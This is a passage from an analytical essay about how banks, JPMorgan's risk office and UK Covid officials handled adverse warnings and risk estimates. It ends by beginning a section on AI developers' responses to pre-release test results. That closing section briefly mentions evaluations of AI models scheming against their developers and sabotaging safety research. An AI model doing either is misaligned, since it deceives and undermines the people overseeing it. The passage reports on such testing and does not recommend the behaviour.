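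Clayton disputed parts of this story a week after the hearing. Its chief executive wrote, in a letter that HuffPost obtained, that the company had never shared clients' reports or data with the agencies and had met with them only to sell its products. HuffPost replied that Johnson had never claimed to have shared client reports. But according to the Commission's final report, Johnson said he had shared some of the company's results. Naked Capitalism (2010), a finance blog also critical of the agencies, cautioned that people who joined in attacking them might be diverting attention from their own role.

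Johnson acknowledged that Clayton had hoped to profit from the meetings. Neither version of events includes Clayton warning the investors who would bear the losses. Clayton eventually helped New York's attorney general investigate what banks had withheld from investors, in return for immunity from civil and criminal prosecution, according to HousingWire's *Clayton Strikes Deal with NY AG, Will Aid Securitization Investigation*.

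### The banks' defense and the settlements

A waiver could be reasonable. Beal said that banks looked individually at loans that failed review and, as lenders relaxed their guidelines, added their own checks, such as whether a borrower's stated income was plausible. Extra checks produce more failures, and a closer look may show that some of those loans are sound. Some waivers merely gave the lender 30 days after the sale to fix a problem such as missing paperwork.

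Compensating factors are a weaker defense of waivers than they seem, because Clayton already gave Event 2 to loans whose strengths made up for their faults. Unless the bank had removed that option, as Deutsche Bank did, Clayton had considered a waived loan's strengths and found them insufficient. The bank may have known something that Clayton didn't, but the waiver rate can't show how often.

Later settlements with the government showed that some waivers had no such justification. Morgan Stanley acknowledged in 2016 that it had securitized certain loans that neither met the lender's guidelines nor had adequate compensating factors. It had also told investors that it did not securitize loans larger than the value of the home, but from January 2006 to mid-2007 it securitized nearly 9,000 loans that exceeded a broker's estimate of the home's value. One manager asked an employee not to mention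 the bank's higher tolerance for risk, because "we are running under the radar".

JPMorgan agreed to a $13 billion settlement in 2013. One of its reviewers had failed 6,238 of 23,668 loans, and the bank waived about half of the failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How JPMorgan (sort of) copped to mortgage fraud -- and won* (2013). On another occasion, the bank also disregarded a warning from insiders. Its own staff concluded that several pools were full of loans to borrowers who had overstated their incomes and wanted to check every loan and reject the suspect ones, but executives overruled them.

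The banks agreed to these accounts, but no court tested them. JPMorgan's settlement agreement, published by the California Attorney General's Office, states that the parties reached it without a trial or any finding of fact or law. Marianne Lake, the bank's finance chief, said that JPMorgan had not admitted to any violations (Connecticut Public, 2013) and told analysts that the bank might describe the agreed facts differently than others would (Carrier Management, 2013). The settlements do not establish what share of the waivers was unjustified. They also came six to ten years after the banks had sold the loans, whereas the prospect of liability had stopped most banks from buying illegal loans at all.

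## JPMorgan's traders and the bank's own risk models in 2012

A warning can come from another part of the same company. In early 2012, JPMorgan's risk models showed growing danger in a portfolio held by its Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's spare deposits. Staff in the office disputed the figures and replaced one of the models. The portfolio lost about $6.2 billion that year.

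A task force of JPMorgan managers reported on these events in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* two months later. The task force was reviewing its own superiors. Gandel (2013) pointed out in *JPMorgan's London Whale review* that it described its view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The task force's findings about the models are more credible because they embarrassed the bank.

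The portfolio consisted of credit derivatives, which work much like insurance on companies' debts. A buyer pays a regular premium and gains when the companies look more likely to default. The office had bought this protection to offset the losses the bank would suffer in a downturn. In late 2011, management wanted the office to reduce the capital the bank had to hold against its investments. Closing the positions would have been expensive, so the traders added opposite ones, selling protection on other groups of companies. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

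### Two measures of risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, which JPMorgan set at 5%. If the office's VaR was $95 million, it should have lost more than that on about one trading day in twenty. VaR doesn't show how much more the office could lose on those days.

The Comprehensive Risk Measure covers a longer period and much rarer losses. It estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed in only one year out of 1,000. Regulators required it for certain complex credit portfolios after the 2008 crisis, and banks use it to work out how much capital to hold. Specialists elsewhere in JPMorgan calculated it for the Chief Investment Office.

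The office had limits on VaR and several other measures, though not on the Comprehensive Risk Measure. The Subcommittee found that the office breached its limits more than 330 times from January through April 2012, or about four times per trading day. These breaches were not all independent warnings, because a breach that lasts for weeks can count again every day, and the same growing positions pushed up several measures at once. But they gave the bank repeated occasions to ask why the portfolio was growing.

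### The new value-at-risk model

In mid-January the portfolio pushed the office above its VaR limit of $95 million and the whole bank above its limit of $125 million. Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The executives who approved the increase had heard that the office would soon have an improved model.

The office began using the new model in late January. Its VaR immediately fell by half, although the traders had not reduced their positions:

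| Period | VaR from the old model | VaR from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2012 | $132 million | $66 million |
| Average for January to March 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the office, designed the model. The task force found that he had never built a VaR model before. The bank's separate Model Review Group had to approve the model, and did so after limited testing against past results. The task force thought pressure from the office might have led the group to hurry and made it more willing to overlook flaws.

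One flaw was that employees had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand. The reviewers expected the office to automate the calculations, but it never did, according to task force findings reported in the trade magazine CFO. The spreadsheets also contained a formula that measured the change in a rate by dividing it by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This error halved the result, so a rise from 100 to 110 counted as 4.8% instead of 9.5%.

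Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) presents the error in JPMorgan's new VaR model as an example of a very common kind. The bank's task force concluded that the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but could not tell how much it had lowered the VaR. The error may not explain the whole drop, because the new model also differed from the old one by design.

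On April 13 JPMorgan published the average of $67 million without mentioning that it had changed the model. It later returned to the old model. On May 10 it published the average of $129 million and announced that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the end of March.

### The $6.3 billion estimate

On March 2 the office received a new Comprehensive Risk Measure figure of about $6.3 billion, based on its positions on February 22. Peter Weiland, the office's head of market risk, wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage" and were two to three times as high as before. He found it hard to imagine losing $6 billion in a year, given the office's own analysis of the portfolio.

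The bank's head of model risk replied that the portfolio's growth explained the increase. His staff had found that the amount of protection the office had sold rose by $33 billion between January and February. Weiland's staff could check this explanation against the trading records without settling whether the model was right. But the traders kept enlarging the portfolio until March 23, when Ina Drew, the head of the office, told them to stop.

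As a risk manager, Weiland was supposed to question positions like these. The task force found that the office's risk managers were not independent enough of the people they were supposed to check. Weiland's response suggests that a risk manager can still be an insider.

### Which objections had merit

The office's staff said the old VaR model overstated the risk. This was a reasonable objection, because a portfolio of offsetting positions can be much safer than its size suggests. The staff objected similarly to a cruder measure, which added up what the portfolio would lose if every credit spread (the extra interest investors demand for the risk of default) rose by a hundredth of a percentage point. By mid-April the office had exceeded its limit on this measure by more than 1,000%.

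Suppose a bank loses $10 million for each hundredth of a percentage point that spreads rise on safe companies, and gains $2 million for each hundredth on risky companies. The crude measure shows a net loss of $8 million per hundredth. But if risky companies' spreads usually rise five times as far as safe companies', the gain cancels the loss. The insiders were right that the measure left out this difference.

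The hedge works only if risky companies' spreads rise five times as far as safe companies' spreads. If they rise only three times as far, the bank loses $4 million for each hundredth of a point, and a bank with positions ten times as large loses $40 million. The crude measure exaggerated the risk of a balanced portfolio, but it did show that the positions had grown so large that a small error in the ratio could be expensive. In early 2012 the office's offsetting positions did not protect it the way the traders had expected.

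Weiland also had some reason to doubt the $6.3 billion figure. The measure was new, and an estimate that doubles or triples within weeks may well be the result of a data entry error, so the figure was worth checking. Bank officials told the Subcommittee that the measure was for calculating capital, not managing risk. This explains why it had no limit, but banks hold capital to absorb such losses.

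The claim that $6 billion was hard to imagine is weaker, because the old VaR model already implied losses of billions in a very bad year. If daily results are independent and follow a bell curve, we can convert a VaR figure to the scale of the Comprehensive Risk Measure:

one-year loss = daily VaR × √252 × (3.09 / 1.645) ≈ daily VaR × 30

The 252 is the number of trading days in a year, and the fraction adjusts the probability from 5% to 0.1%. The old model's $132 million becomes about $3.9 billion, and the portfolio grew considerably after that. The new model's $66 million becomes only $2 billion. The conversion is rough, since credit losses don't follow a bell curve and the VaR covered the whole office. Still, by halving the VaR, the office made the later estimate look more out of line than it was.

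Distrust of risk models was common after 2008. Kaplan and Mikes describe critics who noted that almost all financial risk models had failed to signal the huge losses of the crisis. JPMorgan's insiders also distrusted models, but they thought the risk figures were too high. The crisis gave them reason to suspect that the figures were too low, especially for a portfolio too large to sell quickly.

### Why the estimate nearly matched the loss

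The closeness of the model's $6.3 billion figure to the actual $6.2 billion loss is partly a coincidence. The Comprehensive Risk Measure estimates a loss that a portfolio has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding in a year, rather than predicting what the portfolio will lose. If $6.3 billion was the correct figure, JPMorgan was extraordinarily unlucky to lose almost that much. More likely, the model underestimated the risk. If the true chance of such a loss was 5%, for example, the model's estimate was too low by a factor of about fifty.

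The estimate also covered the portfolio as it stood on February 22, before the traders enlarged it in March. In early April, news reports revealed the size of the bets and nicknamed one of the traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. Other investors then knew that a very large seller might be unable to get out of its positions. The final loss depended on how they traded and on how quickly JPMorgan got out. The loss JPMorgan announced in May was less than a third of the estimate, so anyone comparing the two figures at the time might have concluded that the estimate was too high.

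But the two numbers matched partly because both depended on the size of the positions. The estimate was useful even if its level was wrong. If the true figure was a third as high, the bank still faced a possible loss of $2.1 billion on a portfolio that had earned around $450 million in 2011. And if the model was wrong by the same proportion every time, the rise in its estimates from one month to the next still showed how fast the risk was growing.

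At the end of January, Iksil had himself called the size of the positions "scary", so the model quantified a worry that already existed among the insiders. As at Thiokol before the Challenger launch, the people closest to the danger did not all consider it acceptable.

### Removing a warning without answering it

A bank that exceeds a risk limit can reduce its positions, raise the limit or change how it measures the risk. Reducing positions lowers the risk but may be expensive. Raising the limit leaves the risk in place, but whoever approves it is on record as accepting more risk. Changing the model can end the breach without anyone having to approve more risk, because the measured risk falls even if the positions stay the same.

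The change also allowed the traders to take larger positions. Under the old model, the office was $37 million above its regular limit of $95 million. Under the new one it was $29 million below, so it could have enlarged the same portfolio by 44% before breaching the limit again. To tolerate the same real risk as before, the bank would have had to halve the limit to about $48 million, and the office, at $66 million, would still have been in breach.

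NASA and TEPCO did not change the outside estimates, but argued that the estimates did not apply or needed more study. Anyone who later looked at the old rocket failures or the 15.7-meter tsunami estimate could see that the question was still open. At JPMorgan, by contrast, a manager who read only the daily VaR report in February would have seen that the office was well within its limit.

Organizations have to replace bad models, and insiders often know best what is wrong with them. JPMorgan could have allowed for this by running the old and new models side by side, asking someone outside the office to explain the difference, and comparing both with the office's actual results. If a model gives half the correct VaR and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed its figure on about 20% of days instead of 5%. Over 40 trading days, that is about eight days instead of two. With a correct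 model, six or more such days would occur only 1.4% of the time, so two months of results would probably have exposed the problem.

This test works only if the results are accurate, and the traders also influenced those. Credit derivatives often have no single market price, so traders estimate their value each day from dealers' quotes. The Subcommittee found that in late January the office began choosing more favorable values within the quoted range instead of the midpoint. By March 16, one trader's spreadsheet showed a $432 million difference between the two methods. JPMorgan later reduced its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. US prosecutors charged two of the traders in 2013 with hiding losses but dropped the charges in 2017, so no court decided whether they had done so deliberately. The understated losses still made the new VaR model look more accurate than it was.

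The finance professor René Stulz, quoted by Kaplan and Mikes, warned that risk management easily becomes "embroiled in intra-firm politics" once it moves away from established quantitative models. JPMorgan's experience shows that the models can become embroiled in politics too. People who dislike a model's result have a reason to change how their colleagues calculate it, because a number is harder to argue with than an opinion.

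Hagan also looked for ways to lower the Comprehensive Risk Measure. In March he proposed dividing the portfolio between two sets of capital rules in a way that would reduce the total requirement. Banks may legally arrange their holdings to save capital, but reclassifying a position doesn't make it less likely to lose money.

### What the bank and its regulators changed

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) called the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems "poor". The bank replaced the office's senior managers and took back pay from those most directly involved. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) reports that the board cut Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, from $23 million the year before. A board committee recommended that directors receive more systematic reports on model approvals and on responses to major limit breaches. It also recommended requiring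 the board's risk committee to agree before the bank hired or dismissed a chief risk officer, which would make it harder for executives to remove someone who brought them bad news.

In January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued consent orders requiring the bank to correct its risk controls. In September, four American and British regulators fined it a total of about $920 million, and JPMorgan admitted violating US securities law.

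Regulators missed warnings too. According to the Subcommittee, the OCC received reports of the VaR breaches and the coming model change but did not question them at the time. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had identified risks in the office's trading years earlier and planned examinations that it never carried out (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014).

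US regulators had already told banks in 2011 to have independent staff check their models, and JPMorgan's Model Review Group was supposed to do that. The Subcommittee therefore made a more specific recommendation that banks tell regulators whenever a new model substantially lowers reported risk, and that regulators investigate why. Regulators would then examine the changes that insiders have most reason to want, although some of those changes will be real improvements.

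In 2014 the OCC issued standards that require large banks to keep risk managers independent of the units that take the risks. The Volcker Rule, which Congress ordered in 2010 and US regulators completed in December 2013, restricts banks from trading for their own profit. JPMorgan's losses strengthened the case for a narrow exception for hedging. The rule requires banks to link each hedge to specific, identifiable risks, so they can no longer justify a portfolio like JPMorgan's as general protection against a downturn.

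Banks also began to publish more about their models. JPMorgan Chase's *Regulatory Capital Disclosures* for the end of 2013 compare its VaR-based estimates with its actual daily gains and losses. This can help outsiders notice when a model's estimates are consistently too low, though a figure for the whole bank may hide a bad model in one office.

In 2016, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed on international rules that apply the test to individual trading desks. The committee began this work mainly because of the 2008 crisis, and countries have adopted the rules at different speeds. Each desk that wants to use its own model to calculate capital must compare the model's estimates with its results, and a desk that fails must use a standard formula. The rules also abolished the Comprehensive Risk Measure and require banks to use the standard formula for all complex credit portfolios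 of the kind it covered. Traders can still argue that the result is too high, but they cannot replace the formula with their own.

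## Epidemic forecasts: Britain in early 2020 and earlier false alarms

An epidemic forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because people who hear it may stay at home and fewer of them then fall ill. This makes past forecasts hard to judge, and officials who remember several frightening ones that did not come true may conclude that modelers always exaggerate. In February 2020, British ministers knew that a new coronavirus might infect up to 80% of the population. They ordered a lockdown on March 23, and a public inquiry later concluded that they should have done so a week earlier.

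### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, including how people are likely to respond, while a scenario is an estimate of what would happen if people behaved in a specified way. The most alarming scenarios usually assume that nobody acts. In *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020) projected about 350,000 deaths in the UK from an epidemic that nobody tried to control. This was a scenario, since they did not expect everyone to carry on as normal. Britain's epidemic modelers often used scenarios. According to *Chapter 5* of an independent report on the pandemic, last updated in 2023, these helped officials see what different policies might do.

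Suppose an epidemic would kill 350,000 people without a lockdown and 50,000 with one, and there is a 90% chance of a lockdown. The forecast is then 0.9 × 50,000 + 0.1 × 350,000, or 80,000 deaths. That figure is useful to someone ordering hospital supplies, but it would mislead a minister deciding whether to lock down, because it already includes the 90% chance of a lockdown. The minister needs the separate figures for each scenario, which show that a lockdown would save 300,000 lives.

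If the minister does lock down and 50,000 people die, the figure of 350,000 remains untested, because it applied only if there was no lockdown. Critics may still say the modelers were wrong by a factor of seven. However, a modeler whose figure really was far too high could also say it was never tested. To tell the difference, observers can compare the outcome with the scenario closest to what people actually did. They can also check the modelers' inputs, such as how fast the disease spread before anyone acted and what share of infected people died.

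### What ministers heard in February

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, examined the government's decisions in its *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (2025). Ministers got most of their scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which combined the views of experts from universities, government and industry. Its subgroup SPI-M-O produced the epidemic estimates.

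Graham Medley, who helped chair the modeling group, told the Inquiry that it was clear in February that the epidemic would overwhelm the National Health Service (NHS). He said civil servants would have known of the concern, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. Ministers also had clear advice about a "reasonable worst-case scenario" in which up to 80% of people caught the virus. In a population of 67 million, that would mean about 540,000 deaths if 1% of those infected died.

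The Inquiry's executive summary, which a local blog reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), concludes that ministers and officials did not appreciate that this scenario was becoming more likely. The words "worst case" may have made it sound remote. In the simplest epidemic model, the share of people who eventually catch a disease, z, depends on how many others each case infects at the start, R:

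z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

If R is 2, about 80% of the population is eventually infected. Early estimates of R for the coronavirus were mostly between 2 and 3, so 80% was close to the ordinary result of letting the virus spread. It was a worst case only because people would probably act to slow the spread.

The government's crisis committee did not meet during the mid-February school holidays, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair it until March 2. The Inquiry, which calls February "a lost month", attributes Johnson's delay to his optimism, his other priorities and his skepticism after earlier disease scares in Britain. He had also received misleading assurances that the country's pandemic plans were robust.

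### A plan written for influenza

The government's action plan of March 3 came from its strategy for pandemic influenza and shared the assumption that officials could slow the virus but not stop it. They would try to contain it by tracing and isolating cases, then delay its spread with measures such as social distancing. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had written that there was "no book or report to pull off a shelf" on handling a pandemic, but he agreed under questioning that the 2011 influenza strategy was a plan (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023)).

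The influenza plan affected how officials interpreted the 80% figure. If most people will catch a virus whatever the government does, a very large number of infections is a reason to spread them over time so that hospitals can cope, rather than to try to prevent them. Under this plan, an estimate could change the policy only if it showed that hospitals would be overwhelmed even with the planned measures.

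SAGE advised waiting to impose restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak. Its members worried about social and economic damage, and the two most senior advisers, Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance, doubted that the public would comply for long, which was a reason to save restrictions for the peak. The Inquiry found that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioral science and did harm. Several government teams were advising on behavior, and Hallett's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second volume of the report, blames this arrangement for fragmented advice that nobody was accountable for. Officials had demanded less evidence for the belief that the public would tire of restrictions than for the modelers' estimate of the death rate.

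SPI-M-O and SAGE would adopt an estimate only after several independent groups had produced comparable ones. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an Imperial College modeler complained that this caused delays. Imperial published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die on February 11, and SPI-M-O did not include such estimates in its consensus statement until after March 1. The rule sensibly protected against one group's mistake, but an epidemic that doubles every four days grows 27-fold in the 19 days between those dates. SAGE could have told ministers about the early estimate at once and labeled it unconfirmed.

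The modelers also lacked information from the government. Medley told the Inquiry that officials had withheld key details of health policy from them (openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*). Ministers also did not state their objectives clearly, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Modelers can estimate a policy's effect on hospital admissions, but they cannot judge whether that effect is enough without knowing what the policy is meant to achieve.

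### How fast the epidemic was growing

The advice to wait also depended on a mistake about speed. Vallance told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that the advice changed when the modelers found that the epidemic was doubling every three days, "instead of six or seven days" (the blog julesandjames (2023) quotes the testimony). The growth over any period is 2 raised to the number of doublings, so a small error in the doubling time soon becomes a large error in the number of cases:

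| Doubling time | Growth in 14 days | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4-fold | 23 days |
| 5 days | 7-fold | 17 days |
| 4 days | 11-fold | 13 days |
| 3 days | 25-fold | 10 days |

An official who expects 1,000 cases a day to become 7,000 in two weeks will be badly unprepared for 25,000. The true growth was probably between the two. The Imperial modeler later estimated that cases were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which is 10- to 14-fold growth in two weeks.

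Reported cases suggested that the epidemic was doubling faster than every six or seven days. Britain had 39 confirmed cases by the time of the March 3 plan. By March 12 it had 590 cases and 10 deaths, according to the figures Whitty gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Confirmed cases had doubled about every 2.3 days. This overstated the growth of the epidemic because testing had also changed. But with a doubling time of six or seven days, cases should have grown less than threefold, and changes in testing would have had to account for the remaining five- or sixfold rise. Whitty recalled that people could not grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large.

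Britain could test so few people that SAGE also underestimated how many were already infected. On March 13 it concluded that there were several times as many cases as it had thought. If there were four times as many, the epidemic was two doublings further along, or about eight days at the true rate of growth. The government had less time than it thought, because the epidemic was both further along and growing faster than it had assumed.

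The government also had to act well before hospitals looked full. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), dated March 20, estimated that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions. With a two-week delay, a government that wants to keep demand within capacity has to act when intensive care demand is a quarter of capacity if demand doubles every seven days, or about a tenth if it doubles every four. According to BBC News, Vallance later said that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust measures precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

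Accounts differ on when SAGE discovered its error. Vallance said it was in the middle of March, and that SAGE then advised introducing the remaining measures as soon as possible. But according to the blog julesandjames, SAGE's minutes do not give the three-day figure until March 23. The modelers' March 20 paper estimates that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days. If the blog is right, the scientists gave their advice later than Vallance's account suggests, and ministers acted on it more quickly.

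In the March 20 paper, the modelers also forecast that London would very likely run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even with new measures. This forecast is hard to score. Some hospitals put intensive care patients in corridors and side rooms and postponed planned treatment, but the NHS never had to turn away emergency patients. The modelers may have been right if the forecast is measured against the capacity London had on March 20, but someone who remembers only that the NHS coped will think they were wrong.

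### The weekend that changed the plan

BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reconstructs how the policy changed. On Friday, March 13, two senior officials from the prime minister's office attended a meeting of scientific advisers, and one of them wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in a notepad. Modeling now showed that the NHS would be overwhelmed even with self-isolation and social distancing, a finding that could change a policy based on the influenza plan.

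On Saturday, March 14, Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, stood at a whiteboard in the prime minister's office with Ben Warner, a data scientist he had brought into government. Cummings said that Johnson and Marc Warner, the head of the AI company Faculty, were also there. A hand-drawn chart showed more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors if the virus spread unchecked. On Sunday, Cummings told Johnson that Vallance supported a "Plan B" to do whatever was necessary to keep the NHS from collapsing. On Monday, the government began advising people to avoid non-essential contact, and Imperial College published an estimate of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything and about 250,000 under milder measures like those in the original plan.

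According to Simmons in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown's dodgy models*, Ben Warner had attended many of the early SAGE meetings. He could therefore take the scientists' estimates directly to the prime minister. This may have mattered more than any modeling of his own, since no cautious officials in between could soften the estimates. Simmons, who is critical of the models, notes that Cummings told the Inquiry the models had not played a big part in the move toward lockdown. Comparing likely patients with available beds did not need a complicated model.

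It is uncertain how much the outside analysts sped up the change. SAGE had found on its own that it had underestimated the number of cases, and some of its scientists were already alarmed. But according to a BBC News report on the Inquiry's findings, Whitty had been reluctant for Britain to be the first country to abandon containment. Cummings has accused the Inquiry of rewriting history by hiding how wrong the experts were, though he has an obvious interest in crediting his own team with saving the situation. In both accounts, official scientists had been advising the government to wait. Much of the false reassurance in this case came from the experts' own estimates.

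### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

By March 23 almost 300 people had died, more than 100 of them in the previous two days, and Johnson announced the lockdown that evening. The Inquiry estimated that if the government had imposed it on or immediately after March 16, England would have had 48% fewer deaths in the first wave up to July 1, or about 23,000 fewer.

The 48% came from evidence by Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial modelers, and from a 2021 paper by Knock, Whittles and colleagues, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They used a model of England's epidemic to estimate how many people would have died if the measures had come earlier. The Inquiry then subtracted that estimate from the actual number of deaths.

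In February 2026 Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation criticized the Inquiry's executive summary for stating that modeling "has established" the reduction. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the regulator judged this wording too certain for an estimate that depended on unavoidable assumptions. Ferguson also confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier. The 23,000 figure therefore assumes that the government advised social distancing on March 9 and locked down on March 16.

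This matters for judging ministers because on March 9 SAGE did not yet know how far the virus had spread, so even a government that followed its scientists' advice perfectly could not have saved all 23,000 people. Moving only the lockdown earlier would presumably have saved fewer, though the regulator did not estimate how many.

The Inquiry accepted part of the criticism. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, agreed that "established" was too definitive and promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. He said the point about voluntary measures did not change the position, because the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model. That is a fair defense of the general finding, but the figure of 23,000 is still not an estimate of what the summary had described.

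Other critics, the professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further and argued that the Inquiry had treated speculative modeling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). A witness who wanted to avoid lockdowns altogether wrote in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* that most witnesses thought the lockdown came a week too late. Hancock thought it came three weeks too late. The Inquiry did not find that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths over the whole pandemic, which killed 227,000 people in the UK.

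UnHerd (2025) objected that the Inquiry had left out studies finding that lockdowns did far more harm than good. If those studies are right, they are a reason not to lock down at all, but a poor reason to lock down late. Suppose infections double every week before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during one. Starting a week earlier would then bring infections down to the same level with two fewer weeks of lockdown. The Inquiry also thought that restrictions before March 16 might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary.

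### Four earlier alarms

Officials in 2020 could remember several epidemics that had turned out much smaller than the published figures:

| Alarm | Highest estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, US, 1976 | 1 million deaths | 1 death |
| Human deaths from BSE, UK, 2002 | 50,000 further deaths, or 150,000 if sheep were infected | About 70 further deaths |
| Swine flu, UK, 2009 | 65,000 deaths | 457 deaths |
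| Ebola, Liberia and Sierra Leone, 2014 | 1.4 million cases by January 20, 2015 | About 19,000 reported cases by then |

In early 1976 a new swine flu virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and infected about 200 others. The US health secretary, David Mathews, wrote in a memo that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans that year. The government's scientific advisers thought such a pandemic was possible but had not predicted one. The virus never spread beyond the base. The government still vaccinated more than 40 million people, then stopped in December because about one in 100,000 of them had developed a form of paralysis called Guillain-Barré syndrome. The outbreak had ended months before the vaccinations began, so they were not the reason there was no pandemic.

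BSE, or mad cow disease, can cause a fatal brain disease in people who eat infected beef. In 2002 Ferguson's group estimated that between 50 and 50,000 more people would die of the human disease. The range was wide because nobody knew how long the disease took to develop, and the few deaths by then could have been most of the total or the start of a large epidemic. The actual number fell within the range, near the bottom, but people who cite the estimate as a failure usually quote only the top figure.

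The 2009 figure was explicitly a worst case for planning. It was based on 30% of the population falling ill and 0.35% of those people dying, or 65,000 deaths in a country of about 62 million. The virus was much milder, and later that year researchers estimated that about 0.026% of patients in England died. Vaccines and antiviral drugs may have saved some lives, but they cannot explain most of the 142-fold gap between the planning figure and actual deaths.

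The Ebola figure came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which assumed no further intervention or change in behavior. The agency estimated 550,000 reported cases and multiplied by about 2.5 to allow for unreported ones. If the same correction applies to the actual reports, there were about 47,000 cases, a thirtieth of the CDC's figure. The outcome was much closer to a second scenario the CDC had also published, in which 70% of patients were isolated or cared for safely and the epidemic was almost over by January. The warning helped to prevent the outcome it described, as governments sent aid and communities changed how they buried the dead. But cases in Liberia began to fall before most of the foreign-built treatment centers opened, so the CDC had probably also underestimated how much people would do to protect themselves.

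### Whether the record justified the discount

These cases gave officials a fair reason for doubt in January 2020. Severe pandemics are rare, and near misses and milder outbreaks are far more common, according to the *Introduction* to the independent report on the pandemic. But skeptics tend to collect examples of false alarms, just as inquiries do with warnings that came true.

Even if the four false alarms were a fair sample, they don't show that the next worst case will be too high by the same factor as the 2009 one, which was 142 times too high. That factor would reduce the 2020 scenario of 540,000 deaths to 3,800, which would hardly call for an emergency response. A standard rule of thumb for short records adds one imaginary forecast that came true and one that didn't, which puts the chance that the next worst case comes true at one in six. The expected toll is then 90,000 deaths, even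 assuming that nobody dies if the worst case doesn't come true.

In January, an expected toll of that size justified expanding testing, planning for restrictions and finding out how fast the virus was spreading. The British government was slow to do these things, although they would have cost little if the alarm had proved false. The expected toll did not justify a lockdown that month, when there was hardly anyone to isolate and the costs would have been enormous.

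By early March 2020 the comparison with past alarms was much weaker, because scientists had already checked for most of the old errors. The 1976 virus did not spread, but the coronavirus was spreading quickly in Italy. The 2009 virus was milder than planners had assumed, but modelers now had estimates of Covid-19's death rate from China, and Italian hospitals were in crisis. BSE might have taken decades to show its effects, whereas Covid-19 put people in the hospital within weeks.

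Of the earlier forecasting errors, only the CDC's in 2014 could still have been repeated in Britain. The CDC had underestimated how far people would protect themselves without orders. The possibility of the same error was a reason to doubt that 510,000 people would die, and it might have justified trying voluntary measures before a lockdown. But the government would have had to start them early enough to see whether they worked. By the time it started them, intensive care admissions were doubling every three to five days, and any measure would take at least two weeks to affect them.

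## What AI developers have done with adverse test results before release

An AI developer deciding whether to release a new model relies mainly on tests, because few people have used the model yet. British officials, by contrast, could compare an epidemic forecast with the number of people falling ill. Developers run most of the tests themselves, but several also give early access to external evaluators, organizations that test models or review safety claims.

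The nonprofit METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models' hacking skills and safeguards. Its researchers Souly, Kirk and colleagues also tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

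An adverse finding is a result that counts against the developer's claim or plan. Developers have responded to such findings, and to similar results from their own tests, in several ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Claude Opus 4, 2025 |
| Add or repair safeguards | GPT-5.5, 2026 |
| Disclose the finding and release the model | GPT-5.6, 2026 |
| Offer a milder reading of the finding | GPT-5.6, 2026 |
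| Delay or cancel the release | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
| Set the concern aside | GPT-4o, 2025 |

### Who controls the tests and the release

Developers choose which evaluators get access, what they can examine and for how long. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "you have to stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily. Clayton, the firm that checked mortgages for banks, depended on its clients in much the same way.

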